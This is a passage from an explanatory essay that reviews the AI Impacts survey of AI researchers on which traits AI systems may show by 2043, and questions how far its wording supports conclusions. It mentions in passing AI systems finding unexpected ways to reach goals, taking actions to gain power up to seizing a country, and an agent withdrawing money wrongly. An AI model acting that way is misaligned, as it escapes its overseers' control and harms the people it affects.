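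*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey with more specific questions, run by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals judged how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents were much more divided on whether systems would take "actions to attain power", the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

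The pattern fits the distinction between unaided work and goals of one's own, but the wording limits how much we can infer. The first trait need not involve much independence, since a chess program finds an unexpected way to achieve its goal whenever it surprises its opponent. The second could describe an AI that seizes control of a country, or one that bids for a government contract because its owner told it to. The question was also about *some* systems, so a researcher who expected a single power-seeking experiment in 2043 could have answered "very likely" while expecting all commercial products to be docile.

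The same survey also shows how sensitive such answers are to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The survey also took place before most of the researchers could have worked with agents like those of 2026, and some would probably answer differently now.

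Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would be limited evidence about which traits people will build in. Karnofsky once suspected that experts were unworried about AI because they saw the difference between tools and agents, but he changed his mind after getting to know more of them. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no academic field then had the relevant expertise, because the risks were partly technical and partly social. AI researchers know a great deal about training agents, but they have no special knowledge of how much supervision a bank will pay for or how a court will rule after an agent withdraws money from the wrong account.
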